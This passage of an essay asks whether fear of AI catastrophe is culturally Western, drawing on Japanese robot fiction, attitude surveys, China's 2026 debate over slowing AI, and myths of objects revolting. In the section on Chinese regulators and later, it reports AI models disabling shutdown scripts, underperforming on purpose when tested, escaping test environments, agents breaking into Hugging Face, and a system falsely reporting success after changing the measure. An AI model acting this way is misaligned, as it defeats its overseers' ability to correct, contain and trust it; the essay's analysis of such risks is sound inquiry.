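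Some evidence suggests that animism itself is more common in Japan. Kureha cites a 1999 comparison in which Japanese students were more likely than British and Irish ones to say that both living and lifeless things have a life or a soul, and a 2020 comparison with American students that had a similar result. But people can also fear a being with a soul, because it might bear a grudge. The historian of religion Ikuo Nakamura, whom Kureha also cites, studied the memorial services that Japanese communities held for whales, which people often cite as proof of a traditional harmony with animals. He concluded that the whalers held them out of fear of the animals, which was quite different from kindness.

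### Revolt and ruin in Japanese fiction

Kitano says that all Japanese robot characters, unlike Čapek's or Asimov's, have an affectionate bond with humans. Plenty of them do, but not all.

*R.U.R.* opened in July 1924 at the Tsukiji Little Theatre in Tokyo, under the title *Artificial Humans*. Makoto Nishimura, a biologist, disliked its picture of artificial people as slaves and built an alternative, Gakutensoku, a golden giant that could change its expression and move a pen. He exhibited it in 1928. As an example of how differently East Asians regard humanlike machines, MacDorman and colleagues quote his remark from that year that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are "nature's grandchildren". The example is fair, but Nishimura was partly replying to a play in which robots exterminate the human race, so he knew the idea and had an argument against it.

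On the official Ghost in the Shell website, the AI researcher Yōichirō Miyake lists Tezuka's *Astro Boy* and *Metropolis* among works that portray AI as the equal of humans, and connects this with Shinto's "eight million gods". In *Metropolis* (1949), however, an artificial child called Michi discovers that it has no human parents and leads an army of enslaved robots against the city. The comic ends with the question of whether humans will one day destroy themselves with their own overdeveloped science. In "The Blue Knight", an *Astro Boy* story from the mid-1960s, a robot who hates humans for their cruelty to his kind founds a robot state, and Astro Boy ends up on his side in the war that follows.

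The "Future" part of Tezuka's comic *Phoenix* (1967–68) is closer to the present debate. In the year 3404, people live in five underground cities and leave their decisions to huge computers. Two of the computers disagree about what to do with a pair of fugitives and decide on war. The human leaders obey. Nuclear explosions destroy all five cities, and the human race dies out except for one man, whom the phoenix has made immortal. He waits through billions of years of evolution until people appear again.

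Neither of Tezuka's computers hates anybody, and the people in the cities can no longer overrule them. An essay in e-flux criticized popular fiction for ignoring this sort of automated disaster. Tezuka's ending gives humanity a second start, however, so the story depicts extinction only in Émile Torres's weak sense.

In essays published after his death in 1989, Tezuka complained that people saw *Astro Boy* as a vision of happiness through technology. He had meant to show the damage science does when it advances rapidly without regard for nature and humanity. This is hard to reconcile with the "quiet acceptance" that Ito quotes, unless Tezuka was describing his readers and not himself.

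In Kobo Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4*, serialized in 1958 and 1959, Professor Katsumi builds a computer that predicts the future. His superiors fear what it might predict about politics, so he tests it on a private individual, who is murdered. The trail leads Katsumi to a secret project to breed children with gills, because the ice caps will melt and the sea will cover the land. It also leads back to his computer, which has worked out how he would think if he knew the future. This predicted Katsumi telephones him, speaks in his voice and sides with the project. It judges that the real Katsumi will never accept what is coming, and the book ends as he hears his killer outside the door. The novel appeared before Norbert Wiener's article in *Science* and I. J. Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines.

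In Shinichi Hoshi's *Koe no ami* ("The Net of Voices", 1970), computers connected by telephone lines collect people's secrets and use them to steer society, and hardly anyone notices. The robot cat Doraemon, whom Yamakawa has mentioned with Astro Boy as a gentler kind of machine than the Terminator, fights an invading robot army in the film *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986). The invaders come from a planet where robots have freed their robot slaves and now want to enslave humans instead.

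Ito's example is also an odd choice. He recalls growing up on *Neon Genesis Evangelion* and looking forward to merging with machines, but the series first aired in 1995, when he was 29. It takes place after a catastrophe has killed half of humanity, and its giant fighting machines keep breaking free of their operators. The central AI of *Ghost in the Shell*, the Puppet Master, is a government program that has escaped its makers and hacks into people's minds.

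These works disprove the strongest version of the absence claim, that the Japanese lack the idea altogether. They are much weaker evidence about fear, because a reader can enjoy a story about the end of the world without expecting it. They also show some Western influence. Tezuka took the title *Metropolis* from Fritz Lang's 1927 film after seeing a single still from it, and Abe knew European literature well. Affectionate robots may still outnumber hostile ones by more in Japan than in America. Lists of examples cannot settle that, so someone would have to count both kinds in a fair sample of stories from each country.

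### How Japan got its reputation

Japan's record is mixed, but Selma Šabanović (2014) argues in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that engineers, companies and government agencies did much to create the image of a nation at ease with robots. She worked for four months in 2005 at a national research institute in Tsukuba, interviewed 25 researchers at other Japanese laboratories, and returned for visits up to 2012.

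Her first example is the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which more than 22 million people visited. About a hundred robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry, and the organizers drew up safety rules so that no accident would put visitors off. At the entrance to the robot pavilion they displayed *karakuri*, clockwork dolls from the Edo period (1603–1868), as ancestors of the modern machines.

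Šabanović doubts this ancestry. The dolls had fallen into relative obscurity, and interest in them revived only in the 1960s, when people wanted an answer to the charge that Japan copied its technology from abroad. In the 1930s, popular pictures of robots in Japan had shown menacing machines arriving from other countries. She uses the historian Eric Hobsbawm's term "invented traditions", which refers to customs that look ancient but are recent.

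Engineers told her similar stories about their own products. Takanori Shibata, who designed PARO, a robot seal for elderly patients, presents it as a continuation of the crafts of his home town, Nanto. Each seal comes with a birth certificate in the style of a Japanese family register. His account omits that he was a visiting scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Zurich during the project. A professor at Waseda University told her that animism lets Japanese researchers imagine a mind in a machine, which many Europeans and Americans cannot do. But Cynthia Breazeal had built Kismet, a robot with simulated emotions, at MIT.

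The anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White made a related argument in their 2023 chapter *Engineering Robots with Heart in Japan*, based on their study of people who build companion robots meant to have *kokoro*, a word that covers both heart and mind. These engineers assume that the Japanese have a special feeling for machines and design robots to bring it out. Their work partly creates that feeling, and the claim that it is uniquely Japanese also distinguishes their robots from foreign ones.

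Kureha traces the scholarly version of the idea to about the same time as the dolls' revival. In 1973 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told an international design congress in Kyoto that the gods had moved from the countryside into buildings, machines and tools, and pointed to the New Year decorations people put on their cars. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, coined the word "techno-animism" in 1983.

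When people in Japanese surveys choose robot carers over foreign ones, their answers may also reflect their views of foreigners more than their views of robots. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist who has long studied Japanese robotics, writes in *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) that elderly people in the ministry's surveys preferred robot carers to foreign ones, though they liked their own children best. Some roboticists Šabanović met also thought robots would fit into Japan more easily than immigrants.

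The affection may still be sincere. If a government and its industries have told people for fifty years that they love robots, many may have come to love them, just as many Scots are sincerely attached to clan tartans that are mostly a nineteenth-century invention. Šabanović also studied engineers, who have a stake in the story, and interviewed them in English, which she admits may have prompted them to explain their culture to a foreigner. Still, her evidence weakens the religious explanation. If Shinto had already made people welcome robots, the ministry would have had little need to persuade them.

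### Questionnaires and reaction times

Researchers have compared Japanese attitudes to robots with those of other nations since the early 2000s, and have seldom found the enthusiasm that Ito's title suggests. In one of the best-known comparisons, published in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked 467 people in seven countries to complete the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a set of 14 statements about interacting with robots, their influence on society and their emotions. The Americans had the most positive attitudes and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were less positive than the researchers expected, and were concerned about the effect of robots on society and particularly about the emotional side of dealing with them. About half of the participants belonged to online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so they were hardly typical of their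 countries.

Questionnaires have a further weakness in Japan. If everyone knows that the Japanese are supposed to like robots, some people will give the expected answer. MacDorman and colleagues had noticed that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as the reason the country accepted robots, but that none admitted to believing in it personally. They therefore added an implicit measure, which infers attitudes from reaction times.

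The researchers wrote to random samples of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 479 Americans and 237 Japanese took part online. Participants sorted pictures and words by pressing one of two keys. In one round, robots shared a key with pleasant words and humans shared the other with unpleasant words. In another round, the researchers swapped the pairs. People press faster when they already associate the things that share a key. A second test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects. The researchers converted the differences in speed into a score on which zero means no difference.

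The Japanese were a little warmer toward robots on the questionnaire. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23, so both preferred people. In the reaction-time test with pleasant words, men at both universities averaged −0.40, meaning they linked pleasantness more with humans than with robots. Both also linked weapons more with robots than with humans, though the link was stronger for the Americans (0.23 against 0.15 for men). The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that the similarities were more striking than the differences, and that Japan's use of robots probably owed more to its economy and government policy than to affection for them.

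Professors at a single university are a poor sample of a nation, and 95 per cent of the Japanese participants were men. The test is also limited because a person may associate robots with weapons through their country's films and news without believing that robots are dangerous. The explanation that Japanese people hide their real feelings does not fit the results particularly well, because the gap between what people said and how fast they reacted was wider among the Americans.

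*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara, Saccardi and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Dutch participants in place of Americans. Its two experiments tested 669 people, using the same attitude scale as Bartneck and a reaction-time test like MacDorman's. The Japanese participants described themselves as more positive about robots than the Dutch did. On the reaction-time test, both groups moderately preferred humans, with no evidence of a difference between them.

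Japanese respondents scored as more worried about robots than Westerners on some dimensions of the attitude scale in Bartneck's work, but as more positive on the same scale in 2023. The samples differed, and attitudes may have changed. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues point out in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* that the scale may also mean different things in different countries, because its makers developed it from the answers of Japanese people. They decided to start again with open questions.

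"Frankenstein syndrome" is the engineer Frédéric Kaplan's version of the theory that Westerners see making a humanlike machine as a transgression, while the Japanese have no such taboo. In one survey, 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan wrote about how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, and researchers sorted their answers into categories. The results went against this theory. In the British sample, 51.5 per cent expressed nothing negative, compared with 29.4 per cent in the Japanese sample. Worries about society and human relationships, such as laziness, unemployment and the meaning of being human, appeared in 37.8 per cent of the Japanese answers and 13.1 per cent of the British ones.

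Answers about which jobs robots should not do gave Kaplan some support. Of the British who answered, 70.8 per cent ruled out work that needs human qualities such as empathy or judgment, compared with 40.8 per cent of the Japanese. Most of the other answers mentioned things like crime and war. So the British may have felt more strongly that some activities belong to humans alone, even though they were more relaxed about robots in general. But the researchers had recruited the British respondents through people who had already volunteered for robot experiments, whose friends and colleagues probably like robots more than the average Briton does. The Japanese were mostly students who filled in the form at the end of a lecture.

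Syrdal and colleagues planned to turn the answers into a proper questionnaire, which Horstmann and Krämer later used to measure general anxiety among Europeans. According to Kureha, a 2015 British–Japanese comparison by some of the same researchers found that the Japanese were more accepting of humanoid robots. A 2014 study of Japanese and European students found both groups about equally positive about robots in general, but the Japanese were more drawn to humanlike ones. In 2017, however, another team found that Americans felt more at ease with humanoids than the Japanese did.

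These results don't reveal a stable national character. The Japanese may mind humanlike robots slightly less than the British do, but the difference changes with the sample and the wording. The studies also covered only robots, mostly ones that look like people, whereas the loss of control that AI researchers discuss would more likely involve software without a body.

### What the Ipsos figures measure

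The market research company Ipsos asks about AI in a yearly survey of more than 30 countries. The June 2025 NDTV column about Yamakawa cited an earlier round in which 25 per cent of Japanese respondents said that products using AI made them nervous, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 64 per cent of Americans. The columnist took this as a sign of a "cultural embrace" of machines.

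In the latest round, from 2026, 47 per cent of Japanese respondents were excited about AI products and services and 31 per cent were nervous, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). Ipsos (2026) gives figures for several other countries in the region.

| Country | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) | Excited for each nervous respondent |
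|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 47 | 31 | 1.5 |
| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 1.3 |
| India | 79 | 63 | 1.3 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 1.3 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 1.1 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | 0.6 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | 0.5 |

The Japanese are by far the least nervous in this group, but they are also much less excited than the people of India or Thailand. Some of this may come from response style, such as a tendency to agree with any statement or to avoid committing oneself. In a 1995 comparison, Chuansheng Chen and colleagues found that Japanese students chose the middle of a rating scale more often than American students, who were more likely to choose the ends.

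Suppose that in each of two countries 60 per cent of people are excited about AI and 45 per cent are nervous, but in one of them a quarter of those who would otherwise agree with a statement prefer not to say so. Ipsos would record 45 per cent as excited there and 34 per cent as nervous, close to the real Japanese figures, although opinion was the same in both countries. A general reluctance to agree lowers both percentages but leaves their ratio about the same, so the ratio in the last column of the table roughly corrects for it. On that measure Japan is still on the side of Malaysia and India, and far from Australia. Response style can therefore explain part of the low nervousness, but probably not all of it.

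The wording of the questions also affects the results. Pew Research Center asks people whether they are mainly excited about AI in daily life, mainly concerned, or equally both, and no more than three in ten people in any country chose excitement. Ipsos lets people agree both that they are excited and that they are nervous, and many in India and Thailand must have done so.

Low nervousness about AI may also reflect a lack of interest. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) uses the same Ipsos series that the columnist took as evidence that Japan embraces AI, but it describes Japanese opinion as strikingly pessimistic. In the 2024 round, which included about 1,000 people in Japan, few respondents expected AI to improve their lives or their society. The article suggests several causes, including a gloomy economy, low trust in government and business, and low use of AI.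 About 40 per cent of non-users said they did not need it. People who expect little from AI have less reason to be excited or nervous about it.

Whatever the reason for the low figure, the Ipsos question was about products and services, so it does not measure fear of catastrophe. A retired teacher in Osaka who never uses a chatbot can truthfully say that AI products do not make her nervous, and still think it quite likely that a government will one day lose control of a military system. An illustrator may be very nervous about AI because companies can train their models on her drawings, but never have thought about extinction. The Sasakawa article lists similar worries about copyright, jobs, privacy, false information and the effect on schoolchildren's thinking. It also cites an April 2023 poll by the news agency Kyodo, in which nearly 70 per cent of the Japanese public wanted regulation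 of AI development.

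## China in 2026: culture against rival explanations

The Japanese evidence is mostly about robots, but the Chinese case is directly about extinction. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the world to develop the most advanced AI more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, was warning that people in the industry seriously believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. No Chinese leader or founder of a Chinese AI company joined in, and some observers looked for the reason in Chinese culture.

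Lily Kuo's article on Chinese scepticism, published in The New York Times and The Straits Times, gave several reasons for it. One was that Chinese media were dismissing the warnings as "fear marketing", which NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* also reports. Another was cultural. According to a Russian summary of the article on the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, Chinese researchers find the *Frankenstein* plot foreign. The summary also reports Liang Fang's remark that everything, including AI, comes from nature, and says the remark draws on the classical idea that heaven and humanity are one.

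### The philosophical version

Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles, had already made this argument in *How Chinese Philosophy Impacts AI Narratives and Imagined AI Futures* (2023). She observed much less panic about existential risk in China than in the West, and suggested that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism might be part of the reason. On her reading, none of these traditions puts humanity in charge of the world. In an old formula, heaven, earth and human beings together make up the world, and people do well when they fit in with the other two. Someone brought up on this idea has less to lose when a machine turns out to be cleverer. Chinese thinkers have also treated constant change as normal since the *Book of Changes*, a divination text about three thousand years old, so they find an uncertain future less alarming.

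Song offers a good reason why Chinese people might not feel humiliated by a superior machine, a humiliation that was one of Turing's worries. But a Daoist who doesn't think humans are supreme can still object to being killed. Her reading is also selective. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi wrote in the third century BCE that humans are the noblest beings under heaven because they alone have a sense of what is right.

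Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who works in China, gives another cultural explanation, which draws on different parts of Chinese tradition. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) points out that Confucians and Marxists both want to free people from material necessity, which would be a reason to welcome machines that do the work. Chinese officials also have an interest in explaining attitudes to AI by culture. China Media Project, which studies the state media, describes coverage of Xi Jinping's remarks on AI that presents enlightened attitudes to the technology as arising from something unique to China. The Japanese engineers and officials whom Selma Šabanović studied made much the same claim about Japan and robots.

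### What Chinese regulators wrote

Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control for at least two years. In September 2024, a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator published the first *AI Safety Governance Framework*. It stated that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and introduced a principle of "preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

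The committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. On the same day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering". In the framework's preface, the committee notes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether the technology will develop faster than people can foresee or control. The committee lists threats to human survival among the risks that need prompt action, and wants research on shared rules for catastrophic risks.

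It also cites industry reports of specific incidents. Some models resisted shutdown by altering or disabling the shutdown script to continue their tasks. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested. Others broke out of a closed test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The passage doesn't suggest that the models felt resentment or wanted freedom, so a reader who had never heard of *Frankenstein* could easily follow it. The 2024 scenario, in which a self-aware machine seeks power, is closer to the films.

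Krikke wrote that people in Asia usually regard AI as a tool. The committee does call AI a tool for raising productivity, but in the same sentence it describes AI as a science that extends human intelligence and might produce something beyond human control. It evidently sees no conflict between the two descriptions.

The framework is guidance, not law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), the text of a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A May 2026 policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and officials have begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for them. But NDTV reports that no Chinese law requires companies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

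Officials also rank the dangers differently than Amodei does. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyberattacks second. Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times that he did not mention human extinction.

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia, told Reuters that "Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and prioritize them. His organization tries to bring the two sides together, which gives him a reason to stress agreement, but the frameworks support his claim. He and Liang, who work for the same organization, could both be right, since Liang was describing Chinese culture and Tse was describing experts. Many of the Chinese experts probably learned of the danger from American research, as the committee did with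 its incidents. That would be diffusion, which is consistent with the origin claim but refutes the absence claim for one influential group.

### Five explanations of public calm

Public opinion differs between the two countries. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI products and services excited them, compared with 33 per cent of Americans. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites another survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks. These figures have the same weaknesses as the Japanese ones, and Ipsos's Chinese panel is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Even so, a 50-point gap is too large for these problems to explain fully.

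Five explanations are available, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | Who should be calm | What should disturb the calm |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | People raised in Chinese traditions, under any government | Nothing in the short run |
| Trust in the state | People in any country who think their government can step in | A visible failure to contain an AI system, or a threat from beyond the state's reach |
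| Position behind the frontier | Engineers and officials in any country whose models trail the best | Catching up |
| Suspicion of American motives | People who hear the warnings from American companies | The same warning from a Chinese scientist |
| Limits on public debate | People speaking under their own names or to a pollster | Anonymity, or official permission to discuss the subject |

Xinhua, the state news agency, suggested three reasons for the optimism: practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards, and a society used to rapid change. It did not mention Confucius or the unity of heaven and humanity.

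### The state and the frontier

The best evidence for trust in the state is a survey by the public-relations firm Edelman, in which 86 per cent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. People in China also saw how much their government can do when it locked down whole cities during the pandemic. One person quoted in Kuo's article pointed out that the authorities can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could convince the Party that something living inside a computer was a threat to it. The government has also held up AI before, in 2023, when companies delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished the rules.

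The Edelman figure is probably too high. In a 2024 study by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, about 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. The researchers then gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view of the Party. Support fell to between 50 and 70 per cent. That was still a majority, so the finding weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

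Trust in the state does explain why official worry concentrates on AI that Beijing cannot switch off. Chen warned that two American systems, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, cutting the power in Shanghai would not have stopped them. But trust alone does not make people calm. Singaporeans also tend to trust their government, and 58 per cent told Ipsos that AI made them nervous.

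Chinese laboratories trail American ones by months or more, according to researchers quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint (2026) carried. Some engineers consider the apocalypse a distant concern. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab says in the same report that people in American laboratories may simply see more dangerous things. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that American companies hope to use AI to build better AI and think a runaway acceleration might be close. Chinese companies are trying to do the same, but American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, so they think that moment is still far off. If Chan is right, the two groups have the same theory of the danger but different views of how soon it will arrive.

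This explanation predicts that Chinese engineers will worry more as they catch up, and there are early signs of this. Mythos alarmed Beijing, and in August the Chinese company Z.AI claimed to have matched it. In July, Z.AI's co-founder, Tang Jie, had told staff that they would spend two years on AI that improves itself. He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", mostly to understand how AI makes decisions.

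Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies how to make self-improving AI safe, has watched a system report that it had completed a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. 张 (2026) quotes him in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* ("When AI starts upgrading itself, how do humans keep hold of the steering wheel?") as saying that AI is still a tool and talk of doomsday is exaggerated. He nevertheless thinks people may face a real question about whether they can understand and control such systems, and this combination of views would be quite ordinary at an American university.

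A laboratory's distance from the frontier cannot directly explain the views of a shopkeeper in Chengdu who doesn't know how many chips Z.AI owns. It may matter indirectly, because the American public hears warnings from the staff of its own companies. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* attributes Chinese enthusiasm to a national fear, which the shopkeeper may share. The essay goes back to an unfinished novel that the reformer Liang Qichao wrote in exile in Japan in 1902. Liang imagined China in 2062 as a superpower where visitors from all over the world listen to a descendant of Confucius lecture in Chinese. This fear could reasonably be called cultural, but it comes from a century of military and economic weakness and has little to do with Song's account of humanity's place in nature.

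### Motives and silence

Western critics also accuse the AI companies of spreading fear to make money, but Chinese critics have a further reason for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote the essay that called for a slower pace. In it he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and that America should keep restricting chip exports. A Chinese reader would not need to draw on Daoism to conclude that the plan would keep China in second place. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is not receptive to a pause shaped by American firms.

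Chinese officials were suspicious of the proposal but still took the danger seriously. The day after he complained of fearmongering, Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" and argued in the same editorial that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Kendra Schaefer, who researches Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

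Some Americans dismiss the warnings too. President Trump called the opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when Xi visited Washington later that month, neither government agreed to slow down, but both agreed to hold talks on the risks, with the next meeting due by November. The two presidents come from very different cultures but reached similar positions, which the rivalry between their countries explains more easily than culture does.

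Researchers could test this explanation directly by showing Chinese readers the same warning under an American name and a Chinese one, but nobody seems to have done so. The Chinese media summaries that AI Frontiers collected mostly treated Western essays on AI as credible, so readers may distrust the companies' proposals more than their predictions.

Censorship makes this harder to judge. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote a blog post in September that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) translates parts of it. Liu thinks AI could lead to communism, with everyone better off, or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies own nearly everything. He breaks off his description of communism because he is afraid it won't get past the censors. He expects AI to program better than he does within a year and says he has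 "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced systems. The post shows that a Chinese engineer can express a good deal of dread about AI in public, though Liu fears monopoly and lost work rather than extinction.

Companies say less than individuals do. By Concordia's count, only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported any safety test results in the year to May 2026. Schaefer expects that Beijing would withhold information about a serious incident, as it did with COVID-19. If so, Chinese people would hear less than Americans do about the kind of event that frightens people.

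But the limits on debate do not stop people from admitting that AI worries them. In a 2025 survey by the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, 71.59 per cent of respondents were concerned about good jobs and the effect of AI. Among young people, only the cost of housing and living ranked higher, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*. The same article estimates that 72 per cent of Chinese workers do jobs that need physical presence or manual skill, compared with 47 per cent of Americans. Most Chinese workers therefore have less reason to expect a chatbot to replace them soon.

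Some of the visible enthusiasm is probably fear left over from the layoffs of the 1990s. More than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". According to Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, people learned that their only option was to adapt. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told Semafor that "Fear of Being Obsolete" now drives people.

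### How much is left for culture

Very little about the views of Chinese officials and AI researchers needs a cultural explanation. They describe losing control of AI much as Americans do, and a few connect it with human survival. They give it a lower priority than Amodei does, as one would expect of people who think the danger is further off, distrust the Americans proposing a pause, and serve a government that worries most about its own stability.

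The wider public is harder to judge. If Chinese philosophy were the main cause of its optimism, people raised in the same traditions elsewhere should also be optimistic, and other people less so. The evidence doesn't fit either prediction well. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnically Chinese, but Singaporeans are almost as likely to be nervous about AI products as excited. Indians and Thais are nearly as excited as the Chinese, despite having very different religious and philosophical traditions. Like the Chinese, they have seen new technology arrive together with rising incomes over several decades.

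Taiwan would be a better comparison, because Singapore differs from China in many other ways. People in Taiwan celebrate the same festivals and read the same classics as people on the mainland, but they have a free press, elect their government and have little reason to believe Beijing about American motives. If they turned out to be as calm about AI catastrophe as mainlanders, culture would be a much stronger explanation. No one has yet asked both populations the same question about extinction, and for now the other four explanations and rising incomes can account for most of what the surveys show. Culture may still influence how people talk about AI, for example whether they call it a companion or a rival, but it isn't needed to explain why Beijing refused to slow down.

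## Machine-revolt and loss-of-control ideas from outside the English-speaking West

Surveys cannot show whether anyone would have thought of a machine revolt without Western prophecy, films or engineering, because almost everyone alive now has had some contact with all three. Old stories are better evidence, as are books from countries where few people read English. Some stories resemble the modern fear closely and others hardly at all, so it is useful to grade them on a scale, with each step closer to the modern argument.

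1. Things that somebody has made act on their own.
2. They turn on people.
3. They do so because of the goals they are pursuing, and not out of spite.
4. Humanity as a whole loses.

Marvin Minsky's machine, which turns the solar system and everyone in it into computing hardware, has all four features. The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* lack only the third, because they resent their masters. A Chinese story in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book from about the fourth century CE or earlier, has only the first. A craftsman shows King Mu an artificial man that sings, dances and, at the end of the performance, winks at the king's concubines. The king wants to execute the craftsman, who hurriedly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer.

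### Grinding stones that grind people

Early in the *Popol Vuh*, the sacred history of the K'iche' Maya of highland Guatemala, the gods try to make beings who will remember and worship them. They carve people out of wood. These people look and talk like humans and soon fill the earth, but they have no hearts or minds and forget their makers. The gods send a flood and jaguars against them. Then the wooden people's own animals and kitchen tools attack. The dogs and turkeys say that their owners ate them, so now they will eat their owners. "We shall grind you like maize", say the grinding stones. The pots, sooty from years on the fire, burn them in return. The wooden people climb onto their houses, which collapse, and run to caves, which close in front of them. Their only descendants are the spider monkeys.

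Each object inflicts what it has suffered, so this is revenge, as in the Japanese tale of Kyoto's discarded tools. The whole population dies, but the gods later make better people out of maize, so in Émile Torres's terms this is extinction only in the weak sense.

The wooden people were themselves created, and the story is closer to the AI debate when seen from the gods' side. The gods wanted creatures who would serve them, but the capable creatures they made ignored them, so the gods had to destroy them all and start again. The gods were still strong enough to do this, whereas AI researchers worry that human makers might not be.

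That story is set in an earlier creation, but the sixteenth-century friar Bartolomé de las Casas recorded a similar prediction about the future. He reported that people in Guatemala expected the world to end again, this time by fire, and that their grinding stones and pots would then turn against them. This prediction is much better evidence of fear than a story about the past. But Las Casas called the event a "judgment", which is Christian wording, and he described the stones as grinding wheat as well as maize. The Spaniards brought wheat to the Americas, so at least some of his wording dates from after they arrived.

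Some 2,000 miles to the south, the people of Huarochirí, a mountain province near Lima, had a similar tradition. Francisco de Avila's *Narrative of the errors, false gods, and other superstitions and diabolical rites* is a parish priest's account of beliefs he wanted to stamp out. In it, the sun disappears for five days, stones knock against each other, and the mortars and pestles rise against their masters, as do the llamas. In a Quechua collection of the same traditions, published in English as *The Huarochirí Manuscript*, the episode is called the death of the Sun, and the mortars and grinding stones eat people, again with no motive given.

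The Moche, who lived on the north coast of Peru, left no writing, but they painted what looks like the same event. On a wall of the Huaca de la Luna, one of their temples, weapons and pieces of warriors' clothing have arms and legs and are taking men prisoner. Jeffrey Quilter, in *The Moche Revolt of the Objects* (1990), argues that this mural and scenes on pottery show a version of the myth. In his reading, an owl and a woman, who stand for the night, lead the revolt until a god surrounded by rays, who stands for the sun, defeats them and restores order. The archaeologist Patricia Lyon had objected that the details of the paintings do not match the written story, but Quilter replies that the basic ideas do. If Lyon is right, the Moche may have been painting a different story, but it was still one in which equipment captured its users.

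These peoples did not think of objects as lifeless. According to Anthropology Book Forum, Steve Kosiba's introduction to the essay collection *Sacred Matter* (2021) describes indigenous American societies in which things and places are persons who have voices, influence decisions and demand recognition. Joi Ito and others think a similar belief explains why the Japanese are relaxed about robots. In Guatemala and Peru, as in medieval Kyoto, people who held such beliefs told stories in which neglected or overworked objects attack their owners.

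### Servants that will not stop

Stories in which a made thing causes harm without malice are rarer before the twentieth century. One of the best is by Lucian, a Syrian who wrote in Greek in the second century CE. His character Eucrates describes travelling in Egypt with a magician who could dress a pestle and make it work as a servant. Eucrates overhears the spell and orders the pestle to fetch water, but he does not know the words that stop it. When the house begins to flood, he splits the pestle with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water.

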